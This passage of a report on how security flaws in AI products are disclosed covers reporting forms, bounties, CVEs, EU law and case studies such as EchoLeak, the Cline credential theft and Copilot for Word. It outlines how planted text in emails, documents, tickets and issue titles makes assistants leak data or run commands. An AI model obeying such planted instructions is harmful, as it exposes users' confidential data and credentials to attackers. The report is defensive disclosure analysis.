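A researcher whose finding affects several products has to report it to each vendor separately, and perhaps to the companies that supply the underlying models. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms ranged from seven fields (OpenAI's security bounty) to 53 (MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems). Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. Developers told Longpre's team they needed to know the exact version of a model and how the reporter had reached it, for example through a website or another company's product, but most forms asked only for the model's name or left these details to an open text box.

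The researchers then built a reporting tool called FLARE-AI, after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The experts included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. FLARE-AI therefore requires only six fields but offers up to 30, depending on the answers to three opening questions:

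- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone exploit it deliberately?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material? Even possessing evidence of this may be illegal, so the tool directs the person to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report.

FLARE-AI uses the reporter's other answers to produce a report in a standard format that software can read, and suggests who should receive it. The reporter can send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once, or download it and send it privately. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy by default, to avoid creating a central store of unpatched flaws that attackers might try to steal.

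FLARE-AI makes it easier to send a report, but vendors can still reject it. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft would each apply their own rules, so one might pay for a flaw that another excludes. Longpre and colleagues tested early versions with security researchers, who used them to report flaws they had already found. The team has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. Most of the organisations the team consulted were in North America and Europe.

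Piao and colleagues suggest that companies building on someone else's model should either forward relevant reports to its maker or tell researchers which model they use. Microsoft's Copilot terms do part of this by directing reports about OpenAI's models to OpenAI. But an outside researcher may not be able to tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the software around it, and prompt injection often involves both.

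A vendor's confidentiality terms can also make disclosure harder. Under its public bounty, Anthropic lets researchers report similar vulnerabilities to other companies, but asks them not to reveal any details of a flaw in its own products to a third party until they have written confirmation. Researchers can follow both terms by testing each product and reporting each result separately. This is harder when the finding is a class of flaw, because explaining the flaw in one company's product may largely explain it in Anthropic's too.

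### Proposals for reporting safeguard bypasses

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute want vendors to adapt ordinary disclosure practices to AI safeguards, the measures that stop a model from producing forbidden output or taking forbidden actions. In September 2025, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that the two bodies supported the bounties OpenAI and Anthropic had begun to offer. They proposed principles for programmes that pay for reports of bypasses and for programmes that only receive them. According to Professional Security, the principles draw partly on the institute's experience of judging a Gray Swan contest.

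The NCSC groups indirect prompt injection with jailbreaking as a way to bypass safeguards. The largest vendors mostly separate the two, accepting prompt injection as a vulnerability when it harms another user and sending jailbreak reports elsewhere. If one programme handled both, researchers would not have to choose a category, but its staff would need to judge both data theft and dangerous content.

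Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, discusses how open such programmes should be. The NCSC thinks open programmes attract a wider variety of reports, while invitation-only ones make risks easier to manage. It suggests letting anyone take part but giving trusted testers extra access. Parsons, an executive at the bug bounty company Intigriti, which sells both public and private programmes, recommends public ones with a narrow scope, partly because they help vendors find people to invite to private ones.

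In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), who test models for dangerous output, object that the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for biological jailbreaks impose confidentiality with no end date. Participants may be unable to warn another company whose model has the same weakness, or to publish even after a fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that exact prompts and harmful answers should stay secret, but want researchers to be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable deadline.

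Barton-Cooper and Gleave also claim that a researcher who does not join one of these programmes has nowhere safe to report such a jailbreak directly. This seems too strong for Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for widely effective jailbreaks involving biological threats. The criticism applies better to Google, which relies largely on feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons, they found no way to describe a method of attack and got no acknowledgement of their report.

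For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade each jailbreak by a common standard, notify all the affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. CERT/CC has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. They see FLARE-AI, which can send reports to CERT/CC, as a first step. Developers, who now control both the grading and the timetable, would have to agree to take part.

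### Safe harbour

Testing a product for flaws can break its terms of use, and in some cases the law. Many vendors therefore offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that did not, probably partly because vendors with more developed policies were also more likely to mention AI.

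Anthropic sets the usual conditions. Researchers must act in good faith, avoid other people's accounts and data, and exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists. If they do, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over the research, but it reserves the right to decide who has acted in good faith.

Such a promise binds only the company that makes it, which is a problem for research on agents because they often connect to services run by someone else. OpenAI, for example, requires anyone who tests connections made through the Model Context Protocol to comply with the other service's terms as well. A researcher who wants to test a class of attack on ten vendors' products needs permission from each vendor, and judging by Piao and colleagues' figures, several will probably not have offered it.

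Jailbreak research has less protection. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that asking a model for harmful output breaks developers' usage policies, and that a safe harbour for security research may not apply if the same policy excludes jailbreaks. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, which Brown and Jaycox say allows security researchers to report such problems. The exception offers some reassurance but is less specific than a promise not to sue.

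### Why many findings get no CVE

Even when a vendor accepts a report and pays for it, the flaw may never get a CVE, the public identifier that customers and security software use to track it. This happened with flaws that the researcher Aonan Guan found in three AI tools from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. The tools work inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. Their designers had trusted the titles and comments that people attach to a project, and Guan showed that a stranger could use this text to make the tools reveal secret keys.

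All three companies paid Guan, but none issued a CVE or a public advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid $100 and added a warning to its documentation. Its 2026 terms set the same payment for reports that lead to a documentation change. Without a CVE or advisory, some customers who stay on an older version of such tools may not learn that it is unsafe, and security scanners that look for known vulnerabilities would not warn them.

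The vendor usually has the first opportunity to assign a CVE, so an attack that it considers expected behaviour is unlikely to get one. Customers also need a CVE less if a product runs entirely on the vendor's servers, because they have nothing to update.

Vendors can use the CVE process for AI products when they choose to. The flaw that let planted text run code through GitHub Copilot has a CVE, and so does the chain of flaws that Varonis found in Copilot Personal, even though Microsoft runs that product on its own servers. An opinion piece published by techUK (2025), a British trade association, is therefore too sweeping when it argues that the process was designed for fixed lines of code and will not work for AI threats.

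Many AI security problems still have no CVE record. In a round-up from early 2026, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, listed a CVE for only one of eight incidents. Eight incidents are a small sample, and an incident can cause harm without involving a new flaw in a product. Still, someone relying on CVE records to follow attacks on AI products would have missed most of those incidents and all three of Guan's findings.

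## What happens after a flaw is reported?

Vendors respond very differently to reports of similar flaws. Some fix the product, others call the flaw a known issue, and one did not reply until the researcher had disclosed the flaw publicly. The table gives the published dates for six cases.

| Product | Reported | Vendor's reply | Fix | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | January 2025 | Accepted, date not given | Begun in April 2025, finished in May | 11 June 2025 |
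| Cursor | Not given | "Known issue" | Advice to users | August 2025 |
| Google Antigravity | Not given | "Intended behavior"; later on a list of known issues | In progress in November 2025 | November 2025 |
| Cline | 1 January 2026 | 10 February 2026 | Begun on 9 February, finished on 17 February | 9 February 2026 |
| Copilot for Word | 6 March 2026 | 9 March, confirmed on 31 March | Partial fixes on 3 April and 14 July | 28 July 2026 |
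| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models (hidden reasoning) | Not given | All three acknowledged the report | By August 2026 | August 2026 |

### EchoLeak, from report to repair

Aim Labs, the research department of the start-up Aim Security, spent about three months working out how Microsoft 365 Copilot operated before it found EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Copilot send out confidential information without an employee clicking anything. When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches the company's files and chats and the employee's mailbox, and gives the model whatever looks relevant, which can include an email from a stranger. Microsoft used several defences to stop such an email from influencing what Copilot did with internal data, including a filter for planted instructions and a list of approved domains. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click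 AI Vulnerability*, reports that Aim got past all of them.

The claim to be first needs some qualification, since Greshake's group had included data theft without a click in its 2023 talk. Ravia's fuller version makes a narrower claim, that in earlier attacks either the user had to point the assistant at the attacker's material or the attacker could get only limited data. EchoLeak still needed the employee to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email, but an attacker could make this likely by covering many subjects.

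Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. In Goldman's *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (2025), Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, says Microsoft tried a fix in April but found further problems in May. Aim held back its research until the repair was complete. Gruss called five months "on the (very) high side" and thought the flaw's novelty was one reason. It took time to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) dates the final patch to May.

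Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June, the same day Aim published its research. The flaw's public record, reproduced by GCVE (2025), shows that Microsoft had reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April, about when it first tried a fix. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, higher than the 7.5 given by the US National Vulnerability Database. It said no customers had been affected and none needed to do anything. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft published the advisory only for transparency.

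The coordinated disclosure went well. The vendor took the report seriously, the researchers kept the flaw private until the fix was ready, and customers got a public identifier even though they had nothing to install. But the fix covered only one product, and Aim thought the underlying weakness was common. Gruss named Salesforce's Agentforce as another platform that might have it. Less than seven weeks later, Noma reported ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, to Salesforce.

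Aim proposed the name "LLM scope violation" for cases where untrusted text makes a model use private data without the user's consent. Ravia accepts that this is a form of indirect prompt injection but argues that a narrower name can lead to a better defence. He compares it to buffer overflows, an old kind of bug in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Once programmers had singled out overflows in one region of memory, the stack, they could build a specific check for them. The argument has some force, because a designer who can't recognise every planted instruction may still be able to separate outsiders' email from internal files. But Aim sells protection against scope violations, so it benefits if people treat them as a distinct threat.

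### When the vendor already knows

In August 2025 Zenity Labs reported an attack that used text in a support ticket to make the coding tool Cursor leak a secret key. Many companies automatically turn customers' support emails into tickets, which developers trust as descriptions of work and ask Cursor to read through an MCP server. Cursor replied that the issue was already known, and advised users to review each MCP server before installing it and to use only servers that access trusted content.

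This advice is hard to follow. The server in Zenity's demonstration worked as intended, so reviewing it would have revealed nothing wrong. The danger came from a customer's text, and reading such text is the purpose of a ticket system. Willison similarly objected that attackers have too many ways to get their text in front of a model for users to keep it all out.

Google gave two different answers about Antigravity, its coding tool. A researcher who reported a leak through images in November 2025 said Google had marked the behaviour as intended. About a week later, when PromptArmor and Rehberger published further findings, Rehberger pointed to a Google page that listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues. Google was working on them but would not pay for reports of them.

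The second answer is better, because the vendor admits that the behaviour is a flaw and tells researchers in advance which reports will earn nothing. But a vendor that treats every report as part of a large known problem may overlook easy fixes. For example, removing the request-recording site from Antigravity's list of approved sites would have closed one convenient way to steal data, even though it would not have solved prompt injection.

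"Known" can also mean that the vendor's own staff found the flaw first. Anthropic said this was the case when it declined to pay Paul for the web-fetch gap, then closed the gap within days of his publication. Outsiders can't tell whether a fix was already underway or whether the publicity sped it up.

### Two fixes for Word, and no cure

Microsoft engaged with Måløy's report on Copilot for Word from the start. *Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) records that he sent Microsoft videos, instructions for reproducing the attack and his exact wording on 6 March. Microsoft opened a case three days later and confirmed the behaviour on 31 March, and its product teams began work that day.

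On 9 April, six days after the first fix came out, Måløy got past it with a reworded attack. Microsoft opened a second case the next day, and in June it asked him to postpone publication to 15 July, past the 90 days he had originally offered. The second fix, an upgrade to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came on 14 July, 95 days after the second case was opened. A day later, Måløy repeated the whole attack on the newer GPT-5.6, so the result does not depend on an outdated model. He published on 28 July.

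Måløy's original report described the class of attack as well as the specific example. After Microsoft's fixes he had to change his wording, which he considers progress, but attacks of that class remained possible.

His explanation for this, as iTnews summarises it, is that a model has to read a document to judge whether it is safe, and by then the document has already influenced it. A separate detector would have the same problem, because it would have to be about as capable as the model it protects. This is a good argument against relying on filters that judge what a text means, but a weaker one against fixed limits on what a product may do, which Microsoft and other vendors have used to stop many data leaks. Those limits are hard to apply here, though, because Copilot for Word is meant to take material from one document and write it into another, and the attack does the same.

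Customers could therefore do little except be careful. Måløy advised them to treat outside documents as untrusted, check source material before giving it to Copilot, and review the result before sharing it. Checking the source by eye may miss hidden text, so the most useful precaution is probably comparing the finished report's figures with the originals.

### A report that nobody answered

Adnan Khan's report was about the AI agent that Cline, which makes an open-source coding tool, had used since 21 December 2025 to sort problem reports from the public. An attacker could use the agent to reach the credentials for publishing test releases, and those credentials also worked for publishing the main product.

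In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) describes his attempts to reach Cline. On 1 January he filed a private report through GitHub and emailed the company's security address. He wrote to one of its developers on 8 January and to its chief executive on 18 January. He emailed one last time on 7 February and received only a ticket number. He published on 9 February, 39 days after his first report, and Cline removed the sorting agent the same day.

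Cline wrote to Khan on 10 February that it had also replaced the exposed credentials. The same day, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to hold Cline credentials that still worked, and Khan passed the warning on to Cline. Cline replied that it had revoked every old credential and found no unauthorised releases. But someone at Cline had deleted the wrong token, leaving an exposed one active, and early on 17 February an unknown person used it to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool.

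According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the altered version was available for about eight hours, and its only change was to also install OpenClaw, a legitimate personal AI agent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) links to an account that puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. That figure doesn't prove that 4,000 machines were compromised, since a download does not always lead to an installation. A researcher at the security firm Endor Labs, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), considered the overall impact low because the altered version did not start OpenClaw. Whoever held the token could have chosen a much more harmful program.

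Khan's publication may not have led to the attack that followed eight days later. Before he published, he had found suspicious failures in Cline's release system between 31 January and 3 February that looked like signs of the technique he had warned about. He could not tell whether another researcher or a criminal had caused them, or exactly how the intruder had got in. If the token was already stolen by then, a prompt reply in January would probably have prevented the theft, and deleting the right token in February would have prevented the altered release. Cline later called its response time "unacceptable" and promised to handle security reports faster.

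### A flaw that stopped working

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the report that outsiders could recover their models' encrypted reasoning. In the passage Willison quoted on 11 August 2026, the researchers wrote that they "were unable to launch the same attacks" afterwards.

The attack's failure is good news, but it is weak evidence of what changed, because several different fixes would produce the same result. The companies might have protected the records differently or blocked the kind of request the researchers had been making. A change to the encryption could also keep outsiders' text out of the records, but models would still rely on the records just as much.

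### What "fixed" can mean

A vendor that announces a fix may have done one of several things, which protect users to different degrees.

| What the vendor did | Example | What an outsider can test | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked the reported instance | Microsoft's first Word fix | Whether the original text still works | Whether another wording works |
| Removed an outward channel | Anthropic's change to web fetching | Whether data can still leave that way | Whether the product has other channels |
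| Retrained or replaced the model | Microsoft's second Word fix | How often known attacks succeed | How the model handles unfamiliar attacks |
| Passed the risk to the user | Cursor's advice on MCP servers | Whether the precaution works when applied | How many users apply it |

Removing a channel stops theft through it whatever the attacker writes, but doesn't protect against theft through other channels. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Copilot had another flaw, CVE-2026-42824, which could expose company data when an employee clicked a prepared link. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, as it had fixed EchoLeak a year earlier.

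A vendor's fix can also require the customer to act. Måløy had found that hidden text in an outsider's email could mislead Copilot in Outlook, for example into reporting that the organisation was under cyberattack. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026), published on 14 July, describes protections that isolate untrusted email before Copilot receives it, which is close to the separation that Aim had called for. The protections work only if an administrator has switched on a feature that labels mail from external senders, and Microsoft marks customer action as "required". Yet the same advisory lists the product as fixed and the remedy as an official fix, so a customer who checked only those entries could easily remain exposed.

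This mistake is more likely because some other Copilot flaws require no action from customers. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes one such flaw. Another is the memory flaw that Måløy reported, which Microsoft repaired for every customer at once. An administrator who is used to automatic repairs might not read the next advisory closely.

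Cautious organisations can go further and stop Copilot from using any external email. Office 365 IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a rule that administrators can set up to do this. The rule compares the sender's domain with the organisation's own, so even a message from Microsoft counts as external. It keeps text planted in external email away from Copilot without having to recognise it, but employees can no longer ask Copilot to summarise mail from customers or suppliers. It also doesn't cover the documents used in Måløy's Word attack.

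Users can reduce what an attacker would gain when the vendor leaves the risk with them. After the Antigravity reports, Willison recommended giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker might still steal these credentials but could do less with them.

### Checking a fix from outside

A researcher can install the old and new versions of ordinary downloaded software side by side and run the same attack on both. Cline's command-line tool is downloaded software, and its altered release had a version number, 2.3.0. Cline could therefore compare that release with the previous one file by file, establish what had changed and tell users which version to avoid.

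Once Microsoft replaces a version of Copilot on its servers, nobody outside the company can test an attack against the old one. The CVE record for EchoLeak has only a dash where the affected version should be. People who read Aim's research in June 2025 could not repeat the attack to check whether it had ever worked, so they had to rely on Aim's evidence and Microsoft's confirmation.

The missing version numbers also distort the results of systems that customers use to set priorities. One of these, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates the chance that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. According to GCVE, the system still gave EchoLeak a 7.2% chance in November 2026, about 18 months after Microsoft finished fixing it. That score was higher than those of 94% of flaws. A security team relying on such scores could end up working on a problem that it can't fix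 and that Microsoft says no longer exists.

A further difficulty is that a model may answer the same request differently each time. Suppose an attack worked in 80% of attempts before a supposed fix and then failed three times in a row. If nothing had changed, the chance of this would be

0.2³ = 0.008, or 0.8%.

The researcher can be fairly confident that something is different. But if the attack had worked only 10% of the time, ten failures in a row would mean little, because they would happen by luck in

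0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, or 35% of cases.

The researcher would need 29 failures to bring that figure below 5%. To show with the same confidence that an attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time, they would need 299 failures and no successes. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that the product stays the same, which an outsider can't guarantee. The vendor might change the model halfway through the tests or send some requests to a different one.

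Even 299 failed attempts with the same text are evidence about that text only. Måløy needed very few tests to discover that Microsoft's first fix worked against his original wording, but he learned almost nothing from them about the class of attack, and learned more by trying something else. Researchers who report a flaw are well placed to try variations because they understand why the attack worked, but few of them are paid to keep checking. Microsoft's second Word fix might have passed as a success if Måløy had stopped testing after the first.

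It is easier to verify that a channel for leaking data has been closed than that the model has stopped obeying planted text. If ordinary software stops Copilot from loading images from a certain domain, the researcher can ask for such an image directly, without tricking the model, and get the same result every time. The researcher can then test whether data can still get out separately from whether the model still obeys planted text, while a full attack tests both at once. An outsider can check each known channel with some confidence, but only the vendor can list them all.

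Outsiders have the most trouble finding out whether anyone used a flaw before it was fixed. Aim wrote that organisations using Copilot had very likely been at risk, because no setting could have prevented EchoLeak. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, presumably based on its own logs, which it has not published. In the CVE record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists no exploitation, but it entered that assessment three days after publication, so the assessment probably reflects a lack of public reports more than an investigation.

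Customers' own security tools may not protect them. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that Varonis's Reprompt attack got past the security software companies run on employees' computers and continued after the user closed the chat. During the attack, Copilot's activity on the computer looked normal.

Vendors have access to much better evidence, but Cline's mistake shows that even their honest assurances can be wrong. Cline had carefully checked its published versions and concluded that none was unauthorised, which was apparently correct at the time. But it had not properly checked whether the exposed token still worked.

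### Duplicates, weak reports and triage

Researchers seldom see the reasons a vendor is slow or unhelpful. Staff have to read every report to find the important ones, and most lead to nothing. Even at Google, about five in six of the first year's reports on generative AI didn't lead to a change in a product.

AI has made weak reports easier to write. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project behind the widely used data-transfer program curl, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after a stream of poor submissions, many apparently written by AI. Vendors of AI products face the same problem, and a language model can also describe a flaw in itself that doesn't exist, which a user may then report in good faith.

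Random variation can also lead staff to close a valid report as impossible to reproduce. If an attack works 10% of the time, an employee who tries it five times has a 59% chance of seeing every attempt fail. That chance falls to about 3% for an attack that works half the time, which helps explain OpenAI's 50% threshold. Researchers can help by reporting how many attempts they made and how many succeeded, and by including a video, as Måløy did.

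When a vendor refuses to pay for a duplicate, the researcher has to take the vendor's word that somebody else found the flaw first. A public list like Google's for Antigravity reduces suspicion because anyone can see in advance which flaws it covers. The vendor could also give the researcher the date of the earlier report, which would reveal little about the flaw.

A report about a class of flaws is harder to handle than one about a single mistake. The staff who receive it may not know which team is responsible, as happened with EchoLeak. They can ask engineers to block a particular text and check that the block works, but a problem like "Copilot obeys source documents" has no obvious owner, and no test would show that it was fixed. This may be why Microsoft opened a separate case for Måløy's reworded attack, although his first report had described the general problem. This difficulty does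 not excuse Cline, which went almost six weeks without answering a detailed private report about a specific, fixable configuration.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets deadlines for reporting some of these flaws. It applies to hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Both go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

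This duty would not have applied to most of the reports described here, even if they had arrived after September 2026, because it begins only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. A researcher's attack on a test account shows only that exploitation is possible. On the available evidence, Microsoft would not have had to report EchoLeak or the Word attack.

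The Act also applies unevenly to AI products. It covers a remote service if the manufacturer is responsible for the service's design and the product needs the service to perform one of its functions. Copilot inside the installed version of Word would probably qualify. A chat assistant that people use only through a website probably would not, although its provider may have to report significant incidents under the NIS 2 Directive, a separate EU law on network security. The same planted text could therefore lead to different legal duties depending on how the user opened the assistant.

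Cline's case comes closest to what the Act covers. Manufacturers must also report severe incidents, including those that could put malicious code into a product, and the theft of a publishing token seems to qualify. But the theft happened seven months before the reporting duty began. Cline is also open-source, and the Act exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, so whether a maker would have to report a similar incident today depends partly on how it earns its money.

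If an attacker steals personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies whether or not the software is installed. The organisation responsible for the data normally has 72 hours to notify the authorities. For a workplace assistant, that organisation is usually the employer, and the vendor must tell it about the breach without undue delay. An employer that can't see the assistant's logs depends on the vendor to discover the theft.

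More of the Cyber Resilience Act takes effect in December 2027. Manufacturers of products it covers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, and will generally have to publish information about vulnerabilities once they have released a fix. These rules would make it harder to leave a report unanswered, as Cline did, or to fix a flaw without telling anyone.

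## Does publication help defenders or attackers?

Publishing an attack warns users and other vendors, but it also informs attackers. By 2026 criminals were trying out methods that researchers had described years earlier, although none of the main reports on real attacks links an attack to a particular publication. Defenders seem to have gained more so far, partly because criminals have been slow to attack AI products.

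### How a finding reaches the public

Researchers usually release a finding in several forms. A blog post or paper gives the details, a video shows the attack working, and a conference talk attracts journalists. For example, the security firm Zenity presented AgentFlayer, an attack on ChatGPT, at Black Hat in August 2025 with an accompanying video, and Fortune (2025) described the attack for business readers.

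A memorable name helps people refer to a flaw, since many flaws in AI products have no CVE identifier. But names can make one old problem look like several new ones. AgentFlayer, EchoLeak and ForcedLeak are all indirect prompt injection attacks, and a manager who knows only the names could easily treat them as unrelated.

A conference date also puts pressure on the vendor, which knows when the flaw will become public. The researchers who attacked Gemini through calendar invitations told Google in February 2025. Google had added defences by the time they made the work public in August, the month of the main security conferences.

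### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 Johann Rehberger published a flaw in an AI agent almost every day. The format dates from July 2006, when the researcher H. D. Moore published a web-browser flaw each day for a month. By March 2007 other researchers had run similar campaigns on operating-system kernels, Apple software and the programming language PHP. Some of these researchers gave vendors no warning. Rehberger kept the daily schedule but reported the flaws to the vendors first.

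He first had the idea about two years earlier, when ChatGPT gained plug-ins, according to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025). By 2025 he thought the risk was higher, because agents could call tools automatically and often relied on a person to approve dangerous actions. He hoped the series would help developers and testers recognise common mistakes, and prompt customers to ask vendors whether a product could be made secure at all.

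Rehberger promised more than 20 posts. The final list in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* has 29, 18 of them with a video. The table sorts the posts by the subject in their titles.

| Subject | Posts | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking private data | 12 | ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, OpenHands, Claude Code, Google Jules, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf (two posts), Cline, deep research agents |
| Running commands or taking control | 9 | ChatGPT Codex, Amp Code, Devin, OpenHands, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Manus, AWS Kiro |
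| Obeying text that people cannot see | 4 | Google Jules, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf |
| Other | 4 | Anthropic's MCP server for files, the cost of testing Devin, Windsurf's MCP connections, a demonstration of an "AI virus" |

Rehberger's series is probably most useful for showing that four products from different makers all obeyed invisible text. That gave every other maker of coding agents a good reason to test for the same weakness, whereas a report on Google's coding agent alone might have looked like one company's mistake.

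Rehberger found flaws in every coding agent he examined. Many vendors fixed theirs quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped answering. Some flaws were still open when the series began. He was alarmed that vendors who seemed unsure how to handle prompt injection were still adding riskier features. He doesn't say in his announcement how many vendors fell into each group, and the titles in the final list give little information about this. Two of them, both about Amp Code, describe the flaw as fixed, and two others include a CVE number.

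By this account, private reporting worked with many vendors, though the prospect of a public series may have hurried them. Publication mattered most when vendors had stopped replying, because their customers would probably not have heard about the flaws otherwise. Attackers could also learn from it about flaws they could still exploit.

A month of bad publicity doesn't necessarily change how a company works. The series described a way to leak data from Cline, but in December Cline began using an agent that read problem reports from strangers and could expose the company's publishing credentials.

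### Talks at Black Hat and DEF CON

Zenity's AgentFlayer attack exploited Connectors, which let ChatGPT read files in services such as Google Drive and SharePoint. OpenAI had assumed that ChatGPT would treat documents only as material to read. Zenity showed that a harmless-looking document with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT search the victim's files for sensitive information and send it to an attacker, without the victim clicking on anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw after learning of it, so Zenity's talk gave attackers an idea but probably not a working attack on ChatGPT.

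At the same conference, the Nvidia researchers Lynch and Harang described how designers put filters at several points in an AI product but sometimes leave other points unfiltered. Lynch reviewed earlier attacks on Microsoft Copilot and PandasAI, an open-source data analysis tool, and then demonstrated new ones on the coding tool Cursor. SC Media reports that she had told Cursor's makers about the problem, and that they added some optional safeguards but did not fix it. An optional safeguard protects only people who know they need it, so in this case a public talk could directly help users. Harang also advised designers to assume that prompt injection will succeed and to build their systems accordingly.

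Rehberger spoke at DEF CON in 2026 about flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, including one in its memory that Microsoft had already reported as fixed. By then AI had become a large part of such conferences. In *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026*, Rousseau (2026) counts 35 of the 121 briefings, nearly 29%, as relevant to AI security. The count includes talks about using language models to attack other software. Rousseau's employer, Straiker, sells security for AI agents.

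Zenity returned to Black Hat that August with attacks on AI browsers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. In one demonstration, a hijacked browser sent unwanted messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts. Showing similar weaknesses in five companies' products makes it hard for any of them to dismiss the problem as a rival's mistake. But attackers can also learn from such a talk before every vendor has fixed its product, and the five vendors may need very different amounts of time.

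### The case for publishing

Supporters of publication argue that users can protect themselves once they know about a flaw. Rehberger's post on Cline, for example, included advice on keeping data safe. But few ordinary users read security blogs, and some precautions are impractical. Companies with security staff benefit most, because they can switch off a risky feature or restrict what an agent can reach.

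Publication can also make a vendor act. Cline removed its vulnerable agent the day Adnan Khan published his findings, after leaving his private reports unanswered for 39 days. Anthropic closed the gap in Claude's web browsing within six days of Ayush Paul's article, though it already knew about the problem.

A third benefit should come from other vendors checking their own products, but the record is disappointing. OpenAI had three months to learn from PromptArmor's report on Superhuman before PromptArmor reported the same kind of leak in Codex. The benefit is probably larger than it looks, though, because outsiders would not hear about a vendor that read the Superhuman report and fixed the same flaw in its own product without announcing it.

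Researchers also need published work to build on. Almost everything known about indirect prompt injection comes from people who tested an earlier finding on a new product or tried to defeat a published defence. Secrecy would have slowed attackers too, but it would have hurt defenders more, because they have to understand the whole class of attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works.

### The case for delay or partial release

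The main argument against immediate publication is that one class of attack can affect many products at once. An attacker can try a published working example on every product that makes the same assumption. Reruns after Gray Swan's contest showed that attacks do carry over to some extent.

Delaying publication is most useful when the vendor can fix the vulnerability quickly. Superhuman disabled its vulnerable features within three days of PromptArmor's report, and a delay that short does users very little harm. The case for delay is much weaker when a class of attack has no complete fix, because there is no obvious point at which to publish. A delay may still give vendors time to limit the damage, for example by removing a way for data to leave the application.

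Many researchers therefore publish which assumption failed and what an attacker could do, but withhold the exact text of the attack. Håkon Måløy did this with his attack on Copilot for Word, and the organisers of Gray Swan's contest gave most of the successful attacks only to the affected labs and to government institutes.

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) describes a formal version with two tiers. Schwarz, an independent researcher, tested three commercial models and one small local model for 41 patterns in which a model gives text more authority than it should. The public tier contains the method, scoring rules, summary results and cleaned-up prompts. Where a model's answer included potentially dangerous details, such as specific commands or file locations, Schwarz replaced them with placeholders. The restricted tier contains the complete records, which are available to affected companies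 and, under confidentiality, to peer reviewers.

Readers of the public tier have to trust that the restricted records support the results. As a partial remedy, Schwarz offers reviewers and companies a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the archive that changes if any part of the archive changes. Someone who receives the records later can use it to check that Schwarz has not altered them since making the commitment, but the string can't show that the tests were sound.

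Two-tier release also leaves companies whose products Schwarz did not test with no clear right to the full records, even though those products may have the same weakness. These companies would have to rebuild the attack from the public description, as an attacker would.

Partial release gives more protection when the missing part is harder to replace. Paul tried several cover stories before he found one that Claude accepted, so withholding the successful one would delay an attacker for some time. Goodside's examples from 2022 needed only a sentence or two of ordinary English, and anyone who understood the idea could have written new ones. As models get better at resisting simple attacks, the exact wording matters more, so withholding it makes more sense.

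### Are flaws that AI tools can find still secret?

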